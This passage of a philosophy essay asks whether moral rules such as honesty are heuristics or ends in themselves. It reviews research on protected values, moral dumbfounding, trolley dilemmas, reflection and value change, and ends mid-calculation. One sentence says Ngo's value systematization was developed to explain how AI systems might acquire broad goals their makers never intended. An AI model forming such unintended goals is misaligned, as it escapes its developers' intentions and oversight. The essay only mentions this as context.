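If avoiding the harm had infinite value, even a one in ten million chance of causing it would be too much, because a ten-millionth of infinity is still infinite. But people approved the wheat in 43 per cent of such cases, so they can't have been weighing an infinite loss. They might have treated a tiny chance as no chance, but another experiment varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. People found violations of protected values more acceptable when there was less harm, although people usually say the amount makes no difference.

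Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That fairly describes people's claim that these values are absolute, although many people kept the claim even after thinking of an exception. Those who gave it up may still value the thing for itself, just as Nora may value honesty for itself and still lie to save a life.

*Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) suggests reading moral principles like the generalisation "Tigers are striped", which remains true although a few tigers are white all over. Someone who says that lying is wrong may mean it this way. She could then allow exceptions without changing her mind, and could still value honesty for its own sake.

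In one of the experiments, Baron and Leshner let 50 people choose among several explanations of why an action was unacceptable. One option was that the benefits are sometimes great enough to justify the action, but people can't recognise those situations, so it is best never to do it. This is Hare's defence of firm rules, and people chose it in only 9 per cent of cases. In 38 per cent, they said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. So people rarely think of these rules as heuristics. This counts against the claim that people know the rules are only useful, but Sidgwick and Hare didn't claim that.

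### Julie and Mark

When people keep a moral judgment that no longer serves its purpose, that should be a sign that the judgment comes from a heuristic. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) looked for this in *Moral dumbfounding* with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who sleep together once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked students whether this was all right, then argued with those who said no. If they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out.

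Only 20 per cent of the students approved at first, and 32 per cent by the end. Many of the rest ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. Jonathan Haidt concluded that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. Sunstein takes the incest taboo to be a heuristic that prevents real harm in most families but misfires in this one. But a student who thought incest was wrong in itself would also run out of reasons, because she would have no further reason to give.

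Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students never accepted that the act was harmless. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

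Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of the 21 changed their minds, and 15 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or thought they had to assume there was no harm. Similarly, Nora agreed to imagine an undiscoverable lie but still half expected someone to discover it.

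In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to object. Only 14 of 53 students believed both that Julie and Mark had come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 still disapproved. After interviews in which the students could reconsider, just one kept a judgment that contradicted his other beliefs.

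The same study produced some of the best evidence for Sidgwick. Many students thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is *inherently* wrong, even if nobody gets hurt. When the researchers asked them for a further reason, about 71 per cent mentioned bad consequences for people in general. So most of them defended even their belief in inherent wrongness by its usefulness. However, the researchers had asked for a further reason, and consequences are an easy one to give.

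In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) argued that endorsing a reason isn't enough to show that it guided the judgment. They still found dumbfounding when they excluded only participants who had also mentioned the reason themselves and, in some of the studies, applied it consistently to other cases. This standard is reasonable, though a person can have a reason without being able to state it or apply it in every case.

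People may also think of harm only after they have condemned an act. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla found in *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours* that people presumed harm to others even when a taboo act was described as harmless. In two of the three experiments, people presumed symbolic harm only when they didn't have a second task. If that harm were the basis of their judgment, it would probably have come to mind with less effort. Still, someone who comes to believe an act is harmful only after condemning it may be sincere. While she believes this, researchers can't tell whether she would object to the act if she thought it was harmless.

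### Trolleys and brain scans

Joshua Greene, who worked with Baron on the experiments in which people seemed to count well-being twice, has used brain scans to argue that many moral rules are heuristics. He started with two well-known cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people would divert it. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people wouldn't push him, although one person would again die instead of five.

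In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned volunteers while they judged many dilemmas. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active when the dilemma, like the footbridge case, involved harming someone up close. Greene proposed a dual-process theory, in which a fast emotional reaction makes people reluctant to push and slower reasoning leads them to conclude that five lives are worth more than one. He later compared the emotional reaction to a camera's automatic settings, which are efficient in common situations and unreliable in unusual ones.

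Greene's group also reported that people who approved of harming someone up close took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a reaction first. But Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and found that the difference disappeared when they removed dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the harm, usually quickly.

A 2008 experiment by Greene and colleagues gave better support. Volunteers searched for digits on a screen while they considered dilemmas. This slowed their decisions to sacrifice one person to save several by about three-quarters of a second, but didn't slow their refusals. However, the volunteers were no less willing to sacrifice someone, whereas we might expect them to be less willing if the extra task had interfered with their reasoning.

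Michael Koenigs and colleagues found in 2007 that six patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion were unusually willing to harm one person to save others. This suggests that emotion normally makes people refuse, but it doesn't show that the refusal is a heuristic, just as brain damage that left a mother indifferent to her son wouldn't show that her love had been one.

Later tests have made the theory look too simple. Bartels (2008) concluded that moral rules play an important but context-dependent role in people's judgments. Bago and De Neys (2019) reported that people who chose to save the greater number after thinking had usually given the same answer under time pressure, so most of them didn't need slow reasoning to correct an initial refusal.

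Guy Kahane and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the usual dilemmas set an intuitive rule against an unintuitive calculation. They added cases in which the intuitive answer was the utilitarian one, such as telling a white lie to spare someone's feelings. The differences in brain activity mostly corresponded to whether an answer was intuitive, not whether it was utilitarian. If Nora refused to tell a white lie, she would be overriding an intuition. So we can't assume that people who follow a rule are reacting quickly and people who think about well-being are reasoning.

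### Berker's objection

Suppose the dual-process theory were correct. Greene and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer thought it would give people a reason to distrust their intuitions about cases like the footbridge. Selim Berker examined their argument in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), and thought its best version went roughly like this:

1. The intuition against pushing the stranger is a reaction to harm being up close and personal.
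2. Whether harm is up close and personal makes no moral difference.
3. So the intuition responds to something that makes no moral difference, and people should give it no weight.

The second step is a moral claim. Berker argued that the argument depends mainly on this claim, and that no brain scan could establish it. He also thought people could work out what their intuitions respond to by comparing cases in thought, without running experiments.

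He also doubted the first step, using an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Five people are sitting on a large turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will then strike and kill a bystander. Pushing it is close and physical, yet many people think it permissible, so nearness alone doesn't explain their reaction to the footbridge case. They may care about the difference between using a man's body to stop a trolley and killing him as a side effect.

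Greene accepts that science can't produce a moral conclusion without a moral premise, but he thinks the premise can be one that nearly everyone shares. In a 2009 study, his group found that 31 per cent of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, while 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch. Hardly anyone would say that murder by switch is better than murder by hand. Anyone who rejected the push but accepted the trapdoor would therefore have reason to doubt one of those answers.

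This is a good reply, but its evidence comes from a questionnaire rather than brain scans, so it doesn't answer Berker's point about neuroscience. The experiment also doesn't show *which* answer people should change. More than a third still objected to using the trapdoor, where nobody has to touch the man. They may have been reacting to something else that doesn't matter morally, or they may believe it is wrong to use a person in this way.

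### What is the rule a heuristic for?

To show that an answer comes from a misfiring heuristic, we need to know what the person was aiming at. If Nora says that murder kills more people than suicide, anyone can check the figures. But if she says that a harmless lie is wrong, a utilitarian can call this an error only by assuming that well-being is the target, which she denies. Berker raised this problem for Greene, and Sunstein admits that it makes moral errors much harder to demonstrate than factual ones.

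The same problem arises when researchers describe rules as biases. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron includes protected values among common biases in decisions. He openly defends utilitarianism, so his standard is clear, but a person who rejects that standard needn't agree that she is biased.

She can also turn the argument around. Suppose she thinks morality is about treating people with respect. That can be hard to judge, and deaths are easy to count, so she could say that utilitarians have substituted the easy question for the hard one. On her view, their heuristic usually works because people who respect each other are generally better off, but it gives the wrong answer when it implies that someone should push a stranger off a bridge. Sunstein mentions this reversal himself.

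A utilitarian might answer that well-being must be more fundamental because people turn to it when their rules conflict, as Sidgwick noticed. But people also turn to rules when they can't predict what will be best for everyone, so the same reasoning would make the rules fundamental too.

Sunstein himself replies that we can identify some moral errors without relying on a contentious moral view. He thinks people who defend moral duties use heuristics to judge those duties, just as utilitarians use heuristics to judge well-being. For many of his examples, he assumes only that consequences count for something in law and policy. That assumption is enough for the air bag example, and it may persuade someone who had forgotten that a penalty could make products less safe. It won't persuade someone who has considered the consequences and agrees that they count for something, but thinks that desert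 outweighs them.

A more neutral test is whether people's judgments are consistent. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the descriptions of the same programmes gave the number who would die instead, most preferred the gamble. Only the wording changed, so we can see that something has gone wrong without relying on a theory of morality.

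*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing effects* reports that, in choices about the environment, people with strong protected values gave the same answers however the researchers worded the outcomes, whereas people with few such values changed theirs. If protected values were careless heuristics, we might expect the wording to sway the people who hold them. Baron and Leshner's volunteers were less consistent when they called a harm unacceptable at any price and then accepted a small risk of it. Neither result shows whether people hold firm rules for the sake of well-being.

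Whether honesty is a heuristic *for Nora* is a narrower question, and we can answer it without agreeing about morality because we can judge her rule by whatever she is trying to achieve. If she drops her objection to a lie once she is sure it is harmless, her heuristic gave the wrong answer by her own standards. If she still objects, a utilitarian may think she has the wrong values, but he hasn't shown that her objection was a failed attempt to promote well-being.

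## Does reflection uncover deeper values or make new ones?

Nora may decide after a year of thinking that she only ever wanted honesty for the sake of trust, even if no utilitarian can prove it to her. There are at least three possible explanations. She may have discovered something that was already true of her. She may have reasoned about what is worth wanting and changed her ends as a result. Or she may have formed a simpler value and then reclassified honesty as a means to it.

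### Finding out what one already wants

If Nora made a discovery, there must have been a fact about what she wanted that she could get wrong. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defend this kind of view in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They think a person's intrinsic desires are lasting states that depend on what her brain treats as a reward. She doesn't create an intrinsic desire by deciding she has one, and she can be sincerely mistaken about which ones she has.

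In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes a possible mistake of this sort. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but she would reject those feelings if she knew they came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. Betty may have joined to impress Beatrice and then come to care about the cause itself, as Allport's sailor came to love the sea. The origin of her feelings therefore doesn't show that she only ever wanted Beatrice's good opinion. Whether her passion would survive Beatrice moving to another country is better evidence of what she values than how it began.

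Some desires plainly rest on a belief. Loeb (1995) imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The desire vanishes. Loeb also imagines a philosopher who wants to become a lifeguard and then learns that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. His desire would only weaken, perhaps because he wanted the beach as well as the money.

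Richard Brandt, whose theory of desire Silverstein used, proposed cognitive psychotherapy, a general method for finding mistaken desires. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that a person using it draws on accepted science, publicly available evidence and logic. She repeatedly and vividly pictures all the facts from these sources that would have a specific effect on her desires. Brandt called this reflection value-free because nobody tells her what to want. He counted a desire as irrational if it would fade under this treatment, and proposed that "good" should mean rational to desire.

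He expected the treatment to work mainly on accidents of upbringing. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter by the philosopher Adrian Piper, describes these as childhood associations that spread from one thing to others like it. For example, a man might dislike all lawyers because his cruel aunt was one. If he paid close attention to how other lawyers differ from his aunt, the dislike might go away.

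For Nora, repetition gives this method an advantage over a single thought experiment. Her parents' punishments left lying with a stored value of −9.4. If she learned as much from vividly rehearsing a harmless lie as from telling one, three rehearsals would bring that value to about −1.2. If she still objected to lying after thirty rehearsals, her objection would be harder to dismiss as a leftover from childhood.

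But a desire can fade without ever having been a means to anything. A nurse who pictures her patients' pain every day may grow numb to it, and we wouldn't conclude that she had cared about them only for some further purpose.

Velleman objects that the same fact can be pictured vividly in different ways, which can have different effects on what a person wants. Suppose Nora wants to consider the fact that a lie comforted a dying man. She could watch a film of his face as he heard it, read a transcript of the conversation, or imagine being the man and believing something false on his last day. All three could be accurate and vivid. The film might weaken her objection to the lie, while imagining being the man might strengthen it. Brandt then needs a reason to prefer one of these representations, and it seems hard to give that reason without relying on a view about what matters.

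Piper objects that Brandt has described a form of conditioning, which might separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones but can't separate rational desires from irrational ones. She also asks, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, why surviving the treatment should count in a desire's favour. On what she calls the democratic interpretation, any desire that survives, for whatever reason, is rational, so a phobia too deep for any fact to shift would be rational. On the elite interpretation, a desire survives only because the person independently recognises that it is rational, so the treatment reveals its rationality rather than conferring it.

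Brandt tried to keep his test realistic by counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation *would actually* diminish it. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper replies that "would actually" still describes an imaginary situation. That reply seems too quick, because a claim about an imaginary situation can also describe how something is now. Sugar that never gets wet is still soluble. Nora's objection to lying might be disposed to fade in the same way. But as with the nurse, the fading wouldn't tell us what was there before.

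### Reasoning about ends

Hume thought people could correct a desire by reasoning only if it rested on a mistaken belief. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he gives the example of someone who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent. If a friend convinces him that it doesn't, he stops wanting it. He hasn't reasoned about whether good taste is worth wanting. Hume didn't think this was possible, because he held that a chain of "why" questions stops at pain and pleasure. If Hume is right, either Nora learned something about the effects of honesty or her ends changed through something other than reasoning.

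Philosophers often group Bernard Williams with Hume because he held that a person has a reason to act only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from motives she already has. In his best-known example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams thought the man had no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. But for Williams, deliberation included more than correcting beliefs and finding means. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would count as one, as well as how to bring it about.

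Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, groups Williams with the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who argued in 1962 that deliberation is about ends. On this view, which train goes to Leeds is an ordinary question of fact, and a traveller starts to reason practically when she considers whether Leeds is worth the trip.

David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that people often begin with a vague aim, such as a satisfying profession, and that their main difficulty is deciding what would count as one. A school-leaver who settles on nursing has made her aim more specific, rather than found a way to bring it about, and she may now want nursing for itself.

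Sylvan adapts a smaller example from Henry Richardson, who wrote a book on reasoning about final ends. A diner wants something light and vegetarian. The only dish on the menu that qualifies is a salad, and on reflection she thinks it would be very nice. She orders it because she wants *that salad*, not as a means to eating something light. If the salad merely seemed tolerable and she needed a vegetarian meal, she might order it as a means. Sylvan adds the case of someone who decides to respect a housemate's privacy and so knocks before entering. In that situation, knocking is what respecting the housemate's privacy consists of, rather than a means of producing respect.

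Telling people the truth may likewise have been Nora's way of respecting them. If so, reflection has given her a more general description of her end. Arpaly and Schroeder also allow for this with what they call realizer desires, in which a person wants something because it would be an instance of what she already wants.

A Humean can easily explain the diner's choice of salad, since the diner already liked fresh vegetables and noticed that the salad had some. The school-leaver's choice of nursing is harder for him to explain. He could say that nursing best satisfied wants she already had, and that she discovered this. But perhaps nothing about her at seventeen determined whether "satisfying" meant useful, absorbing or well paid. If so, she had to decide, and some of what she now wants is new.

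Elijah Millgram went further in *Practical Induction* (1997), arguing that people can learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as they learn facts, and that pleasure and displeasure are part of the evidence. Suppose a lawyer has always wanted prestige for its own sake. She wins prize after prize, finds them all dull, and concludes that prestige isn't worth having. The Humean will say that she wanted satisfaction and learned that prestige doesn't produce it. That may be true of her. But he can say the same about *every* change of ends by supposing a vaguer end behind it, and then no case could count against his view. To make the claim testable, he would have to specify that end beforehand. If the lawyer once said, and meant, that she would want prestige even if it bored her, that is evidence against his explanation.

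Reasoning of this kind could bring Nora to her conclusion without her learning anything about her past. She might start from "lying is wrong" and try to say what counts as a lie. She decides that an actor's lines, a bluff at poker and a story told to keep a party secret don't count. Each time, she finds that she objects to a falsehood only when it abuses somebody's trust. She then adopts "don't abuse people's trust" as the end she had been trying to state. This is partly a discovery, because she already held those judgments. But she could also have kept honesty as an end and made exceptions for these cases.

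### Building a simpler value

In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo describes how a person might move from the exceptions to the new principle. He defines value systematization as learning to represent one's earlier values as special cases of simpler values with a wider scope. He takes the idea from science, where physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's general relativity. He developed it mainly to explain how AI systems might acquire broad goals that their makers never intended.

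Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and gives answers in cases the intuitions didn't settle. Ngo describes someone who strongly holds honesty as a terminal value, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty is only instrumentally valuable, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He also mentions people who gather many separate worries about harm to nature into an identity as an environmentalist, and people whose childhood desire to win games becomes a desire for large-scale achievement. All of these people could have been right about what they wanted before they changed.

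Ngo thinks that people doing this balance two things, which he calls meta-values. One is simplicity. The other is conservatism, meaning the preservation of the values and goals they already have. Some invented numbers show how the balance could decide what becomes of honesty. Suppose Nora has firm views about 20 cases. Six separate rules, one of them against lying, fit all 20. The single rule "do what is best for everyone" fits 15. If each rule costs her an amount s in complexity, and each view she gives up costs her 1, then:

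- keeping the six rules costs 6s
- switching to the single rule costs s + 5

The costs are equal when s is 1. If s is lower, complexity bothers her less, so she keeps her rules and honesty remains an end. If s is higher, she becomes a utilitarian and honesty becomes a means. Her 20 views were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from her taste for simplicity, and we can't learn from it what honesty was for.

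People don't feel an urge to systematize all their preferences. Hardly anyone does so with their taste in food, as Ngo points out. People also sometimes move from general values to more specific ones, which he calls value concretization. For example, a person may start by caring about friendship in general and end up caring mainly about three particular friends.

One critic, replying to Ngo in the discussion of the essay, asks why anyone would make the change. If a person values X, Y and Z for themselves and notices that a simpler W would generate all three, she still cares about X, Y and Z. She might use W to make quick decisions, but she should keep checking it against what she really wants. The critic imagines someone who loves Alice and Bob and works to improve the economy because that helps them. Everyone's prosperity ought to stay a means for him, however many years he spends on it.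 An ideal agent would never forget the difference between means and ends, but humans do forget it, and the critic thinks this is how people who often reason about large populations drift towards utilitarianism.

On this account, Nora has the means and the end reversed. Her end was honesty, and she used "what is best for everyone" as a shortcut for so long that she mistook it for the end, as Mill's miser did with money.

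Ngo agrees that forgetting is probably part of the explanation, but he thinks a larger part is that the old values were never fully defined. Someone with rules against lying and against cruelty may have no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and no clear answer to what counts as a lie. She can keep both rules and leave many questions open, or adopt a simpler value and change what the rules require.

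The critic answers that people do choose when their rules conflict, even if they hesitate first, so in effect they already weigh the rules against each other. Ngo replies that this only moves the gap, because the choice then depends very sensitively on weights that nothing has fixed. He seems right about hard cases. But people can make their values better defined without simplifying them. Another commenter suggests that they might decide case by case which rule wins, and so end up with more complicated values, as chess players learn more and more exceptions to the maxims they started with.

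The same critic says that a preference for simplicity can't by itself determine which values to keep, because having no values at all would be simplest. Nora has to care about simplicity enough to give up five of her views but not all 20, and only she can say where to stop.

Discovering a value can look much like creating one. In one example, someone wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning, and that gear drives a piston. After thinking about the whole mechanism, he wants whichever gear drives the piston to turn, and wouldn't mind a replacement. Ngo counts this as a change in what he values. A critic says he has learned what he valued all along, because he had never considered a replacement before. They agree about what the man would say and do. To settle the disagreement, we would need to know how he would have reacted to a replacement before he thought about the mechanism, and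 perhaps he had no settled reaction.

### The same arguments in a different order

If reflection uncovers values a person already has, the order in which she considers things shouldn't affect which values she ends up with, provided she makes no mistakes. If reflection creates new values, the order might affect the result.

Suppose Nora holds the conviction "honesty matters in itself" with a strength of 5 and "an act is wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off" with a strength of 4. When two convictions clash, she drops the weaker one. During the year she will come across two cases. One is a harmless lie, which makes the convictions clash. The other is Sidgwick's invalid, whom most people would lie to if the truth might kill him. Reading about him adds 2 to the strength of the second conviction if she still holds it.

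| Order | After the first consideration | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid, then harmless lie | "Worse off" rises from 4 to 6 | 6 beats 5, so honesty becomes a means |
| Harmless lie, then invalid | 5 beats 4, so she drops "worse off" | She decides that kindness outweighed honesty, which remains an end |

She is the same woman in each row and applies the same rule to the same two considerations. She should have heard everything before dropping anything. The score would then be 6 to 5 in either order, and honesty would become a means. But this wouldn't show that she had made a discovery, because the score was 5 to 4 in favour of honesty before she began, and an argument supplied the other 2 points.

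Waiting also doesn't help when an experience changes how she will judge what comes next. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He is now inclined to call that change brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would call it insight. Carlsmith doubts that the facts decide between these descriptions. He also thinks that much ordinary change similarly depends on chance. In his example, someone ends up in Delaware reading Seneca because he met Suzy, who loves the Stoics and was about to start a medical residency there.

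These cases are a problem for a family of theories about what is good for a person. Norlin (1995) summarises them as holding, roughly, that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in thought and in imagination, her situation and the lives open to her. In Peter Railton's version, which Murphy (1999) quotes, her good is what she would want herself to want if she also made no errors in reasoning. These theories assume that there is an answer to what Nora would want if she knew everything. So does anyone who says that full reflection would reveal her true ends.

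Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues against full-information accounts by considering major choices, such as between a religious life and a secular one, or a career in the arts and one in business. Whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of its activities, which changes how she judges the alternatives. A fully informed adviser would have to appreciate all these lives at once. David Sobel raised a similar difficulty in 1994. If the adviser learns about the lives by living them one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones, and after living many she can't know what it is like to have known only one.

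Rosati concludes that the adviser's judgments may lack authority over the person she advises. One of her reasons is that these theories identify a person with her present motives, which may conflict with her ideals about what sort of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count such ideals among her motives. This helps if Nora's ideals are clear, but it helps less if she is torn between being scrupulously truthful and being easy-going, because she then has to decide which ideal should guide the reflection that was meant to settle the matter.

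How bad it is for reflection to lead to opposite conclusions depends on what reflection is supposed to do. *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel's paper, explains that people who hold such theories usually think an ideal judge's responses *make* things valuable, rather than track independent truths about value. If there were independent truths, and Nora reached opposite conclusions by reflecting carefully in two different orders, at least one order would have misled her. Without such truths, nothing outside her makes either conclusion mistaken.

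If we use Nora's own values to judge between the two results, the answer can depend on whether we use her values from before or after the change. Forrester considers both options in *The Desire Machine*. If we judge a change of desire by the desires a person had beforehand, nearly every change looks like a loss, including a child's losing the wish to be an astronaut. But if we judge it by the desires she has afterwards, a person would do best to enter a machine that makes her want everything that actually happens. Later preferences can also fail to settle a choice. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and will prefer being married if she doesn't.

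One could require instead that the new desires be a coherent extension of the old ones. Forrester finds this inadequate. Beliefs have to fit new observations, but it isn't clear what plays the role of observations for desires. An adult's desires are also hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five, though nothing went wrong as she grew up. And a person with no desires is coherent. He proposes that some desires fit their objects better than others, which means giving up the idea that only a person's desires determine what is good for her.

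Asking which process Nora would approve of after going through it doesn't settle the question either. Carlsmith points out that someone who had been brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing. Nora would approve of either order, because each leaves her believing that she reached the right answer. Carlsmith also considers the hope that different processes would agree if people reflected long enough. If nine orders out of ten led Nora to trust, that would suggest that something stable in her leads her there, but it might be a weakness, like a susceptibility to one persuasive novel. *Whose expected value?* accepts his conclusion that there is probably no uniquely privileged process of reflection, and raises the same difficulty for the principles an ideal reasoner would use to choose her starting probabilities.

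Carlsmith concludes that people can't just defer to the selves they would become, and have to create themselves to some extent. But he sees limits to this. People can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and few of anyone's possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as they can. That seems right about Nora too. She can discover that she wouldn't mind a harmless lie, if that was true before she asked herself. But if her reactions were unsettled, the order in which she thinks things through may settle them.

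### Experiments on changing moral views

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel tested whether a single case can change people's belief in a moral principle. Participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, then considered a dilemma in which the great majority thought it would be wrong to do what produced the most good. Afterwards they endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change was still there several hours later. That is a fairly quick change for a moral belief, though several hours is a short follow-up.

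These participants gave up some of their principle to keep their verdict on the case, much as some of Baron and Leshner's volunteers did when they thought of exceptions to their absolute values. In both studies, people had a judgment before the argument began and found that their principle didn't fit it. This looks like discovery, provided the judgment about the case is stable.

Such judgments can be unstable, even among professional philosophers. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman varied the order in which people read pairs of moral scenarios, including cases like the trolley on the side track and the man on the footbridge. Order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine that harming someone as a means is worse than harming him as a side effect. So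 some philosophers reached different principles from the same cases, as Nora does in the two rows of the table.

In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would reduce these order effects. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. The order effects were no smaller. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or had held a stable opinion about them beforehand, were no less affected than other philosophers. A short delay might not show what a year of thinking would do, and many individuals could give the same answer in either order despite the average effect. But the results are direct evidence that careful people can reach different principles for no reason they would endorse.

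Arguments can affect behaviour as well. In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported a study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read and discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the others read and discussed one on charitable giving. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. Among students whose campus food receipts the researchers obtained, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

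Most students evidently didn't change their opinions or what they ate for lunch. Those who changed may have already cared about animals' suffering and learned how much of it factory farms cause, in which case their ends stayed the same. Or they may have started to care about animals for their own sake during the class. A questionnaire about meat can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers would have needed to ask students, before they read the article, whether an animal's suffering would matter if it left no person worse off.

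## What should one do with a value that may be a heuristic?

Nora will have chances to tell harmless lies tomorrow, and she may never find out whether she values honesty for its own sake. Her decision is simplest if she already knows that her rule against lying is a heuristic.

### When a rule is worth checking

Suppose Nora keeps the rule only for its results. It gives the wrong answer in one case in 50, and each wrong answer leaves her 20 units worse off. If she follows it without thinking, she loses an average of 20 / 50 = 0.4 units a case. If working out the consequences would take time and effort equivalent to 1 unit, she does better to follow the rule without checking. If the rule failed in one case in 10, she would lose an average of 2 units a case, and checking would be worth it.

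She can also choose which cases to check. Suppose 5 of the 50 cases involve people who are seriously ill, and the one failure is among those 5. She would give up 50 to save 20 if she checked every case, but only 5 if she checked just those 5. It therefore helps to know where a rule is likely to fail. This is usually where the link between the rule and its purpose has broken, as it had for Gloor's rodent.

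Deciding whether to check takes time too. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes an old puzzle. Before a person deliberates, she seems to need to decide how long to deliberate, and before that, how long to spend on that decision, and so on. He thinks people escape this regress through habits, such as thinking more about important choices and less about predictable ones.

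An exception can also do harm beyond its direct results. In *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, a contributor to LessWrong describes staying in jobs and friendships out of loyalty, even when leaving looked better. Leaving would have weakened the contributor's loyalty, which was useful for making decisions when tired or rushed. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly list similar benefits of sticking to a goal: it saves mental effort, protects the goal from distractions, and keeps people motivated while the reward is far away.

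### Rules not to override

The example so far assumes that checking always gives the right answer. But Nora may fool herself, because she is checking whether it is all right to do something convenient. Take the version in which the rule fails in one case in 10, so that on average she loses 1 by checking and gains 2. Suppose that in 5 per cent of the cases where the rule was right, she talks herself into a lie that leaves her 30 worse off. That adds an average loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × 30 = 1.35 per case. She now loses 2.35 by checking and still gains only 2, so she should go back to following the rule.

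Yudkowsky thinks this kind of error is common. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he compares the human brain to "corrupted hardware". Someone may sincerely feel that seizing power would be best for his tribe, but this feeling may be poor evidence that he is right. *Ethical Injunctions* concludes that a person shouldn't do some things even when they seem right, because she is more likely to be mistaken than right.

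Some invented figures show how this could be true. Suppose Nora considers 1,000 convenient lies, of which 20 are harmless. She recognises all 20, but she also mistakes 98 of the other 980, or 10 per cent, for harmless ones. She therefore judges 118 lies harmless and is right about only 20 of them, or about 17 per cent.

Yudkowsky warns that if Nora allows for her bias and calculates again, the second calculation may be corrupt too. If she flatters herself that she wrongly passes only 1 per cent of harmful lies, she will expect about 10 mistakes instead of 98. She will then think that her verdicts are right two times in three and go ahead.

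His other argument is about actions that usually turn out well but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. He counts self-deception among them. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, until the believer finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor.

Yudkowsky isn't sure that any such rule should be absolute, and he gives a hard case. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. A watchman found them and agreed to keep quiet. Haukelid thought about warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission. The saboteurs sank the ferry, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky proposes a rule against ever murdering an innocent person who has helped you, yet he says he can't criticise what Haukelid did.

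The argument from self-serving error is strongest when breaking the rule would benefit the person judging it, and much weaker when the rule itself benefits her. A landlord who reconsiders his rule that tenants must always pay on time has little motive to find exceptions, and may have kept the rule for selfish reasons. Yudkowsky also notices that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always argue for a looser rule, which Nora could use as a warning sign. He advises asking whether a rule still makes sense before one is tempted to break it, and Hare likewise reserved critical thinking for calm moments.

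### When the value may be terminal

Nora may not know whether honesty is a heuristic for her. Suppose a harmless lie would gain her 3 by sparing her an awkward evening. If honesty is one of her ends, the lie also costs her 10. If honesty is only a heuristic for trust, the lie costs nothing, since trust isn't at risk. A natural proposal is to multiply the 10 by her credence that honesty is terminal:

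- credence 0.4: 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is more than 3, so she should tell the truth
- credence 0.2: 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than 3, so she should lie

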